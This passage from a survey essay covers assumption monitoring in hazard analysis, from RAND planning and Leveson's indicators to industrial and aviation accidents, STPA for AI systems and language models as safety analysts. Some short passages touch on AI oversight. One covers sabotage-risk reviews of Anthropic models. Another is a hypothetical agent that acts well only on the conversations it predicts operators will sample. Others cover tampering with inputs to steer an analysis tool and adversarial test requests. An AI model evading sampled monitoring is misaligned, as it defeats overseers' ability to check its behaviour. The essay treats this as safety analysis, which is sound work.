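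METR (2026) had done something similar in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Part of the evidence was a small internal survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

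Anthropic's own assessment has also changed since 2025, when it judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low," because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

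Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A critic in this position can show that an argument relies on the wrong premise, but largely has to trust the developer's account of the facts.

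## Watching assumptions after deployment

An expiry condition in an assurance case is useful only if somebody notices when it is met. Army planners had the same problem with plans that looked 30 years ahead, and the last three steps of ABP address it. Once planners know which assumptions are load-bearing and vulnerable, they use these steps to decide what to watch, how to keep an assumption true, and how to prepare for its failure.

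### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

Dewar and colleagues define a *signpost* as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. A *shaping action* is a step an organization takes in the current planning cycle to control that vulnerability, and a *hedging action* is one it takes in the same cycle to be better prepared if the assumption fails. For example, people planning a picnic may assume dry weather. Dark clouds are a signpost that the assumption may fail. No shaping action is available because the planners can't control the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors beforehand.

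The main business example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The project depended on gas prices staying high, and they were high partly because European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners thought this limit might disappear if the Soviet Union reformed, so they identified people who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and treated their rise as a signpost. As a hedge, the company worked to make the platform cheaper.

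A clear enough signpost can be hard to find. One assumption behind the Army 21 exercise was that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. Intervention by the United Nations instead of the United States would count against this assumption, but Dewar and colleagues note that even three such interventions in four conflicts would not be conclusive. They also warn that an opponent can fake a signpost. In a factory, the people being watched can change the measurement. According to Leveson, when the Bhopal plant turned off its refrigeration, staff also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

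Because no organization can take every action at once, Dewar and colleagues decide which ones can wait by asking how soon the assumption might fail, how well people could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to work. An action can wait if a warning will leave enough time for it. If there will be no warning, it can wait only if people could still complete it quickly enough after the failure. Planners should consider taking all other actions now.

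### Leading indicators based on assumptions

Safety engineers have long looked for *leading indicators*, which are signs that an accident is becoming more likely. The chemical industry has mostly tried general ones, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks. Leveson thinks decades of this work have achieved little, and proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind each system. Her indicators are signs that an assumption has failed, has become dangerously weak, or is becoming more or less vulnerable to failing.

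She takes her vocabulary from RAND but changes the meanings:

| Term | Dewar and colleagues | Leveson |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Any event or threshold that clearly shows a change in vulnerability | A change that engineers foresee, such as new construction, with a response planned in advance |
| Shaping action | A step to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better | A step to keep an assumption true and prevent hazards, usually part of the design |
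| Hedging action | A step taken now to prepare for failure | Preparation for failure, including feedback during operation, such as performance audits |
| Assumption checking | No separate term | Asking during operation whether the assumptions still hold |

Her most useful addition is *assumption checking*, because her signposts cover only changes that somebody expected. A faster airliner would be a good signpost for TCAS, since its manufacturer would announce it years ahead. But pilots could start leaving TCAS in the mode that gives no resolution advisories without any announcement, so an auditor has to check for this. Software can do part of the checking by comparing sensor data with an assumption while a system runs, but no sensor records whether an airline still trains its pilots properly.

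Leveson's distinction between shaping and hedging is harder to apply than RAND's. She bases it on control theory, where *feedforward* control acts in advance and *feedback* control responds to measurements. She treats shaping as feedforward and hedging as feedback. People write an evacuation plan beforehand, so she classes it as a shaping action. RAND would call it a hedge because it does nothing to prevent an accident. The Moerdijk example uses RAND's simpler distinction between preventing a failure and preparing for one.

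### Ethylbenzene at Moerdijk

On June 3, 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced its catalyst pellets and were restarting the unit by pumping warm ethylbenzene, a liquid raw material, over the new ones. The plant had done this many times. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, reports that people assumed the procedure was safe because of a 1977 test, done at 130 °C with the catalyst used at the time.

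The catalyst had changed since then. The new one contained more active metals in oxidized form, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Shell had a program of experiments on runaway reactions that could have tested whether ethylbenzene was inert, but the program left this reaction out because everyone already considered ethylbenzene inert, as a Shell safety engineer explained in a talk that KIVI summarized.

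Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* uses the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), to reconstruct what followed. The ethylbenzene did not wet all the pellets. In the dry areas it reacted with one ingredient of the catalyst, with no liquid to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots. As they grew hotter, a second reaction began to produce gas. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned waste gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. No physical safety control had failed before the vessels burst. The explosion threw debris up to 800 meters and injured two people working nearby.

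This assumption was neither unrecognized nor suppressed. People knew about it and had evidence for it, but they lost track of the conditions under which the evidence applied. If the original analysts had recorded those conditions, they could have written an entry like this:

| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst during a restart |
| Evidence and scope | A 1977 test at 130 °C, with the catalyst then in use |
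| Signpost | Anyone proposes a catalyst with a different composition, or a change to the plant that affects restarts |
| Response to the signpost | Test the new combination, including at hot-spot temperatures, before loading the catalyst |
| Shaping action | Require the supplier to keep the composition fixed unless Shell agrees to a change |
| Hedging action | Install more temperature sensors and faster pressure relief, and keep people away during restarts |
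| Assumption check | Test a sample from every delivery with ethylbenzene, even if nobody has reported a change |
| Owner | The Shell engineers responsible for the process design, with authority to stop a restart |

RAND's timing questions show which of these actions could wait. The new test could wait for the signpost, since a company normally chooses a catalyst well before loading it. The sensors and pressure relief had to be installed beforehand, because nobody can install them once a runaway reaction has started. The sample test is there in case the supplier changes the composition without telling Shell, which would make the signpost useless.

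During the restart, flows and levels swung widely and alarms kept sounding, but IChemE notes that the same things had happened in earlier restarts, so the operators did not recognize the runaway. Those alarms would not have met RAND's requirement that a signpost be clear.

Such a table is easy to write after an explosion. The signpost needs the least hindsight, because anyone who writes "with the catalyst then in use" has already named the change to watch for. The hedges would have been harder to think of, because someone would have had to imagine dry pellets and hot spots. Even the signpost could have failed if the people buying the catalyst had seen the new one as a routine replacement. Leveson's first question about the events is whether the company had a procedure for reviewing changes and, if so, why it had not worked.

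### Warnings without an owner

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, an official helicopter route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to that runway and had a ceiling of 200 feet.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would be only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path. The gap was even smaller farther out over the river. The arrangement therefore relied on the assumption that pilots would see each other and stay apart.

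The same report contains figures for October 2021 to December 2024:

| What the NTSB counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Commercial arrivals and departures | 944,179 |
| Encounters between an airliner and a helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Encounters less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |

That is about 13 encounters a day by the wider definition and two a month by the narrower one. Records from 2011 to 2024 also showed that helicopters had triggered at least one TCAS resolution advisory a month. In more than half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude. This count would have missed some of the most dangerous encounters, because TCAS gives no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 300 feet.

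The larger figure needs some care because early and later estimates of these encounters conflicted, as Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board. Many of the 15,214 encounters may also have been within the rules, since the route itself brought aircraft so close together. The NTSB later recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. The FAA already had plenty of data, but it could not use the data as a signpost without an agreed definition and threshold.

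The FAA also looked at the data in a way that hid the trend. Price told the board that the agency had mostly reviewed encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. She added that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad."

Some people did recognize the danger. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group recommended removing or moving the helicopter route after a near miss at the same place in 2013. Local controllers and other helicopter operators had also raised concerns, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Unlike these groups, the FAA could close the route, and its own rules required it to review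 helicopter routes every year. The NTSB's investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the FAA's failure to review the routes and act on recommendations in the probable cause.

The FAA restricted helicopters over that part of the river within a week of the collision, so it had the power to act. A narrower restriction would have been enough to separate the two paths. In March the NTSB recommended closing that stretch of Route 4 only while airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same strip in the other direction. Those flights made up 4% of arrivals and 5% of departures, but the NTSB acknowledged that closures would sometimes hinder police and Coast Guard flights.

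A working signpost could have been a quarterly limit on encounters in the narrower category, with a named FAA official required to suspend the route when the count exceeded it. Any limit proposed now benefits from hindsight, but even a limit of six would have been exceeded at least once, because the 85 encounters took place over 13 quarters, an average of about 6.5 per quarter.

Leveson recommends writing down the response to a failed assumption in advance, because people tend to avoid or explain away bad news once it arrives. She also suggests assigning the monitoring to an independent group that isn't under pressure to keep operations moving. That group's findings have to reach the people making decisions. Years before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, tests had disproved the assumption that the two rubber seals in each booster joint would fail independently. Leveson writes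 that nobody entered this result in the database at the NASA center where the launch decision was made.

### What 600 metrics missed

Collecting more data does not solve this problem. NASA's shuttle program was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Leveson judged that none of these metrics helped predict the loss or showed that the program was becoming more dangerous.

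After the accident, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions that affected safety. Leveson and her colleagues analyzed its design and listed 250 ways it could go wrong. Shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of these, so only some needed continual attention. For example, approvals might take so long that engineers would start working around them. The indicator for this problem is the time an approval takes. Somebody has to track it, and if it rises significantly, managers have to find out why and bring it down.

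Approval time would be easy to overlook among 600 metrics. It is useful because a rise threatens the assumption that engineers will submit their decisions for approval, and because managers know in advance what they must do about it. Leveson wants every indicator to have a record stating the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. She ranks indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to.

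There is little evidence that such indicators prevent accidents. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where Dokas, Feehan and Imran extended STPA to look for early warning signs. They found 43, six of which the plant was already using. Its managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system, but Leveson reports no figures on whether monitoring the new signs made the water safer.

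### Monitoring assumptions on UK roads

The most ambitious recent proposal covers a whole country's roads. Great Britain had 1,633 road deaths in 2024, slightly more than the year before. El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, argue that road authorities rely too much on past crash data and should monitor the assumptions behind their safety measures. Their method has four steps:

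1. List everyone and everything that influences road safety, from government departments to vehicle makers and ambulance services.
2. Draw a control structure showing the commands and feedback between them.
3. List what each of them assumes about those commands and feedback.
4. Give each assumption an indicator, a threshold, an owner and a corrective action.

In the third step, the analyst uses a checklist to ask whether each command or piece of feedback will be available when needed, arrive in time and be accurate, who has authority over it, and under what conditions it is valid. El Badaoui and colleagues applied these five questions to four links in the system: automatic crash alerts from cars, ambulance journeys to major trauma centers, temporary signs at roadworks, and follow-up of safety inspections. This gave them 20 assumptions.

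El Badaoui and colleagues worked out indicators for four of the 20 assumptions. One assumption is that ambulances take badly injured patients directly to a major trauma center within the required time. Its indicator is the time taken to transfer patients between hospitals. A trauma coordinator monitors it, and the corrective actions include calling an air ambulance. The European Union already uses eight indicators for road safety, such as speeding and seat-belt use. El Badaoui and colleagues propose eight more categories to cover what those leave out, including staff competence, data quality and funding.

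The study shows that people can write such a list for a very large system, but it did not test whether the list works. No road authority used the method, and the study did not compare crashes or survival with and without it. The four worked examples also omit the threshold values that the method requires, so an authority could track the share of inspection findings it resolves on time without knowing what share is too low. El Badaoui and colleagues conclude that their approach contributes to reducing deaths, but they did not measure this.

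They acknowledge that the method depends on good data and could produce an unmanageable number of assumptions, and they leave prioritization to future work. Prioritizing is difficult partly because the method starts from stakeholders and goals rather than from losses, as STPA does, so an analyst has no list of hazards by which to rank the assumptions.

The crash alert example also has a problem with ownership. The operations manager of the emergency call center watches the assumption that a car can send an alert whenever a serious collision occurs. The listed corrective actions are to train operators, install AI-based software for data collection and audit recorded calls, none of which would repair a transmitter that fails in a crash. The manufacturer could fix that fault, but the entry gives it no role.

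## Analyzing AI systems, and using language models as analysts

When a car's crash transmitter fails, its manufacturer can check the design to see which conditions the engineers planned for. A hospital that uses machine learning to predict infections has no such design to consult, because nobody wrote down the rule that the model follows. The developers chose the training data and a measure of success, and a training program adjusted the model's internal numbers until it scored well.

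In Jackson's terms, a learned model has no specification S, only training data and test results, so nobody can prove that the requirement R follows from W and S. Its process model is also hidden. TCAS relied on the rule that no transponder reply meant no aircraft, and an analyst could question this rule because it was in the specification. A learned model may rely on an equally doubtful rule that nobody can find by reading the design. It can also be harder to know who will use a learned model and how. Airlines train the pilots who use TCAS, but anyone can type anything into an image generator.

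### STPA on three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how much of STPA still works under these conditions. They applied the handbook's steps to three systems:

| System | Learned part | Who makes the final decision | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in preterm infants (Netherlands) | Linear regression | Clinician | Death or injury, wasted time, loss of privacy |
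| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions | The software | Death or injury, loss of comfort and autonomy, cost |
| Image generation for video storyboards | Text-to-image models | Artist | Loss of creativity, diversity and quality |

They drew three system boundaries for each case, around stages such as data collection, model development and use, which gave them nine control diagrams. Developers control a model's structure and training data, but not what it learns, which they sometimes do not understand. A boundary around the model alone would therefore contain little that anyone could control, so the diagrams also include the people who build and use it.

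People agree that an aircraft crash is a loss, but they agree less about which outcomes count as losses for AI systems. Rismani and colleagues found that the losses depended so heavily on the setting that no general list would be adequate. They recommend starting from published catalogs of AI harms, from regulations and from the people affected.

Many of the unsafe control actions were human decisions. For example, developers could choose a poor threshold for a filter on harmful images, or run out of time to meet the safety requirements before a launch. A recurring cause across the cases was that the people building a model often use data that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups. The builders then have to assume that the data still describe the world in which people will use the model.

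PHASE is a guideline that adapts STPA to AI. Its authors conclude that STPA's concepts and steps readily apply to AI with a few changes. Their evidence is that they completed three such analyses, which the lead author carried out and co-authors and subject experts checked. Four graduate students then tried a draft of the guideline, and their comments led to clearer wording. Nobody compared the results with those of another method or with later incidents. The authors also warn that a diagram of commands and feedback represents joint decisions poorly, which could matter on a hospital ward.

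### One case from loss to assumption

The developers of the sepsis alert want it to warn clinicians before they have any reason to suspect an infection. The analysis contains enough material to trace one way this could fail:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A preterm infant dies or is injured |
| Hazard | The clinician misdiagnoses the infant |
| Unsafe control action | The clinician orders a blood test too late for an infant who is developing sepsis |
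| Loss scenario | The data team included variables that reflect clinicians' suspicions, so the model learned to recognize worried staff and gives no alert until somebody is already worried |
| Environment assumption | What staff measure and record about an infant does not depend on whether they already suspect sepsis |

Rismani and colleagues list the data team's poor choice of variables as an unsafe control action, whereas here it is the cause of a clinician's late test. They do not state the assumption in the last row, but it follows from asking what must be true for the chosen variables to be safe.

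Suppose nurses take an infant's temperature more often when they are worried about the infant. A model that uses the number of readings would look accurate on old records because that number reflects the nurses' worry. Linear regression is one of the easiest kinds of model to inspect, since a developer can read off the weight it gives to each variable. But a developer who sees a large weight on the number of readings would still have to ask the nurses why they took more readings for some infants.

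Using the alert could also make the assumption false. If nurses come to trust it, they may check quiet infants less often, which would change the records the model depends on. The control diagram also depends on whether clinicians may ignore the alert. If they may, the alert is feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it becomes a command and the model sits above the physician in the diagram. The written entry should therefore expire if the hospital changes its recording routine or makes the alert mandatory, and its owner should be someone on the ward with the authority to switch the alert off.

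### A trail finder and a chat monitor

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers should analyze the hazards of ordinary AI products too. Their example is a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. With suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged these into 50 hazards, again with the model's help.

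Some of the 50 hazards were ones the authors say they would not have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Others add very little. For example, the loss "lack of personalization" comes from the hazard that the system "does not support user customization," which is nearly the same statement. The list is so long because the authors dropped two limits that normally keep an STPA manageable, the focus on severe losses and the system boundary. They admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, and they designed safeguards for only three of the hazards.

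Their most useful result concerned one of those safeguards, a dashboard they had added for monitoring the assistant. The analysis showed that nothing in the design ensured an operator would check it regularly or keep responding to its notifications, so the safeguard depended on an unstated assumption about a person's attention. In response, they planned automated alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

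*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers more capable AI and focuses mainly on the process model of the human in charge. An operator may overestimate or underestimate what an AI system can do, may not know that it is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, or may not notice that the world no longer matches its training data. The operator may also see the problem and do nothing because the organization has come to depend on the system. The paper collects such causes in a table that analysts can use as prompts.

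The researchers tried the table on an imaginary case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. The agency assumes that people planning attacks will use language the agent can recognize. Attackers can break this assumption by adopting new code words, and they have a reason to. The agency can update the agent, but testing and approval take time, and the agent misses threats in the meantime. A usable entry for this assumption would need a signpost for new code words and a limit on how long an update may take.

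In another scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict attacks better than the terms its operators chose. The operators notice that it no longer flags those terms, conclude that it is malfunctioning, and order it to return to the old method, which makes an attack more likely. The operators also check the agent by sampling its conversations, which assumes that the sample represents the rest. That assumption would be false if the agent predicted which conversations they would sample and behaved well only on those.

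Barrett and colleagues found their table straightforward to apply, but they had written it and chosen the case. They limited the table to a human controlling one system in operation, leaving out groups of AI agents, higher management and malicious outsiders. The table includes changes in the environment, but an analyst would have to think about this particular agency to get from that general prompt to attackers deliberately changing their vocabulary. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

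### Handing the search to a language model

STPA takes a lot of work even for small systems. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four types of scenario, so a system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why engineers might want a language model to write these entries.

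Early attempts to use language models for hazard analysis had poor results. According to a summary by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, Diemert and Weber judged less than half of a model's output correct, and Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, who used GPT-4, judged about half correct. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a second systems-based analysis without human help. Neither model used systems thinking or built on its earlier answers, a serious fault in a method where each step uses the results of the last.

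Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better figures by giving GPT-4o more to work with. They supplied the losses, the hazards, some examples and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, all from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA rated the results:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
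|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is hard to believe. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these unrelated hazards. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection," which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios remain. Some of those are also weak, such as a structural failure of the wing that "results in loss of airframe integrity." Leveson and Thomas warn against entries like this, which name a component failure without explaining how control went wrong.

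The authors acknowledge that the handbook may have been part of GPT-4o's training data. One of the first unsafe control actions the model listed was that the automatic brake controller brakes "during takeoff roll," and Leveson and Thomas have almost the same entry for that controller.

In a smaller test, the model was asked which losses each hazard could lead to, using 75 pairs from the handbook. It found every link in the handbook and proposed others, at least one of which was right. In a radiation therapy example, the handbook does not connect a bystander's exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient." The model found this link, which experts had omitted, although both the hazard and the loss were already listed.

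### Agreement with experts

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older method widely used in chemical plants, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for instance, there were no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried to automate the early stages of a HAZOP for a portable water production system. They used several prompting techniques, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and had experts on the system review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present language models as an aid to HAZOP and advise caution in some parts of the process.

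Expert review is slow, so other researchers measure how closely a model's output resembles an expert's, but high similarity can be misleading. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most 13 or so would have been valid. Most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures for people to follow, and each procedure adds an assumption that people will follow it.

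The largest recent comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used newer models. It collected 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation and rate how severe the harm would be, how common the situation is and how well people could avoid the harm. Under the car industry's safety standard, these three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

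The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but they scored poorly on the chain of causes and its fit to the situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score for this was 0.200, from GPT-5.5. The much smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.197, so a stronger model barely helped. Wu and colleagues describe the models as generally good at writing hazardous events, but their scores do not support this.

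The models did poorly at choosing the safety level. The best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over all the levels. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and road type scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased how often they chose the level that requires no special safety measures, from 15% to 41% of the cases for which experts had required such measures.

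The error analysis is the part most relevant to environment assumptions, because the models tended to drop details of the setting. In one case, the experts described a car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while a model wrote of a "straight urban road" and left out the slope and the distance. A designer who read the model's version would not learn that the danger depended on either. The paper's summary of the scenario does not mention a slope, so the model may never have received that detail.

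Another example shows the limits of comparing models with experts. A car is slowing at a junction while a pedestrian crosses 33 meters ahead. The experts rated the danger as easy to control because the driver has room to react, while the model rated it as hard to control. Wu and colleagues count this as the model's error, and under the industry's standard it probably is. But the experts' rating assumes that the driver is paying attention. This kind of benchmark penalizes every answer that departs from an assumption the experts share, so it cannot reward a model for finding an assumption they missed.

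### A tool that analyzes itself

A language model that drafts safety analyses can cause harm, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool and applied STPA to it. In their tool, a model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each command could be unsafe. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip entries that seem unimportant.

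The study tested five models on three conventional systems: emergency braking for cars, a medical infusion pump and automatic landing for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Since the software creates the blanks the same way for every model, the difference must come from how many commands each model put in its control structure and how many blanks it marked as not applicable. If a model leaves a command out of the control structure, the software creates no blanks for it, so filling in every blank still doesn't cover that command.

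Analyzing the tool itself turned up hazards that an analyst of brakes or pumps would not meet. Somebody might tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the supplier might change the model between two runs. Each suggests an environment assumption, such as that the description comes from an honest source. From these hazards the authors derived eight principles for governing such tools, to go with 21 about how to write the analysis. They then checked whether models analyzing the tool would arrive at the same principles:

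| Models | Principles about the analysis (of 21) | Principles about governing the tool (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

The stronger pair also matched all eight governance principles on a second tool, which reviews software code. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability limits the result. The evidence for independent discovery is weaker than it appears in the table, because the instructions for these runs already contained all 29 principles. Tetteh and colleagues scored the results by searching for keywords, so a model could score well by repeating its instructions. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since the weaker pair matched more of the eight principles with no instructions (4.7 on average over three runs) than with the full set (3.0). The keywords also almost never matched in analyses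 of the braking system.

The paper reports a failed replication. In an early run, the models matched all eight governance principles only with the fullest instructions, which made the instructions look decisive. The effect disappeared in a repeat test with fixed settings, which is a good reason to distrust any result from a single run of a language model.

In another test, the 21 principles for writing the analysis did improve the output. The test used 20 requests designed to make the tool misbehave, for example by inventing citations or sounding too certain. Adding the principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This shows that good instructions can make an analysis more careful, but it doesn't show that they help the analysis find more.

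### Generating defeaters

Engineers may have better reason to use a language model to criticize an assurance case than to write one. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) points out that a false statement from a model creates false confidence if it supports a safety claim, but only false doubt if it is a defeater (a reason to doubt the claim). Someone has to spend time dismissing the doubt, but the system is no less safe, as long as engineers don't stop looking for their own doubts because the model has generated a long list.

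In an earlier experiment, described in the thesis *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo generate defeaters and scored them partly by their similarity to known ones. The thesis reports that the model was proficient. But the similarity score is highest when the model repeats a known defeater, so it cannot detect new ones. The thesis also includes ratings of how reasonable the defeaters were, which avoid this problem.

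Viger describes two tests. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. In the other, eight practitioners used the generated defeaters while working on assurance cases. The practitioners added about 32% of these to their cases and found them most useful for checking their own first attempts. About 5% of the generated defeaters were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In the user study, about 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people.

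### New assumptions or familiar ones

Those last two figures are the most direct evidence on whether language models find things that people miss. Most of the other studies could not have answered the question, whatever the models produced:

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared the output with | Could this show that people had missed something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Their own expectations | Only by their own account |
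| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviewers' ratings and links in the handbook | Only for links between existing entries |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini | An expert worksheet | Not from similarity scores |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and eight others | Experts' answers | No |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4o and others | Principles that the authors had already derived | No |
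| Khakzad Shahandashti | GPT-4 Turbo | Known defeaters and ratings | Not from similarity scores |
| Viger | Not named | Defeaters from practitioners | Yes |

Viger's result shows that a model can add doubts that a particular group of eight engineers had not written down. Because the group was so small, it is uncertain how far this applies to others. A ninth engineer might also have added new doubts, and the test did not compare the model with an extra person. Several of Viger's collaborators work for a company that has since built the method into its software.

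Even less is known about how much models repeat published analyses. Raeisdanaei and colleagues judged their model's output largely new compared with the examples in the prompt, but the rest of the handbook and many other analyses were also public, and the model may have repeated those. Repetition can still help, since an assumption that aviation engineers published decades ago may be new to a hospital. But a model cannot repeat a condition that nobody has written down. A model given only official documents would have missed the Swiss control center's habit of leaving one controller on duty at night.

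Several of these results are also out of date. Newer models have far surpassed GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so failures with those two are poor evidence of what models can do now. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the strongest available. But a test that measures only similarity would have the same flaw with a stronger model, which may also have been trained on more of the published analyses.

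A fair test would use a system whose hazard analysis has never been public and whose engineers can answer questions. One team would analyze it without a language model, a second team with similar experience would spend the same number of hours analyzing it with one, and a model would work alone. The hours should include the time people spend rejecting bad suggestions. Repeating each condition with several teams and runs would show whether the difference between conditions was larger than the ordinary variation between teams and between runs.

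Other engineers would then judge every assumption without knowing where it came from, and could use RAND's negation test to do so. The organizers should mix in some assumptions from unrelated systems to see whether the judges reject them. The reviewers who accepted 22 scenarios about the wrong hazards would have failed this check.

The judges would also have to decide when two differently worded assumptions are the same, because a careless rule would count old ideas as new. Tetteh and colleagues first compared entries by their labels, and models that had only used different names appeared to disagree completely. They then compared entries by shared words, but a method based on meaning gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry.

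Judges can still overlook the same assumptions as the teams. Researchers could reduce this problem by using systems that later had an accident or a near miss, and giving the teams and the models only documents from before it happened. The event would have to be more recent than the models' training data, which could otherwise include the investigation report and reveal which assumption failed.

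## How much hazard analyses miss

Researchers need to know how much people miss on their own before they can tell whether a language model adds anything to a hazard analysis. Few have tried to count missed assumptions. The closest studies count hazards, safety requirements or recommended actions, so they measure missed assumptions only indirectly.

Those counts are still informative, because an analyst who misses a hazard usually misses the assumptions tied to it. But an analyst can also find a hazard and miss its assumptions, so the share of hazards missed probably understates the share of assumptions missed. For example, Leveson's hazards for TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, included a near midair collision, but her environment assumptions did not include pilots following TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

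### A claim of superiority

Leveson and Thomas wrote in their 2018 *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison with older methods, STPA had found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

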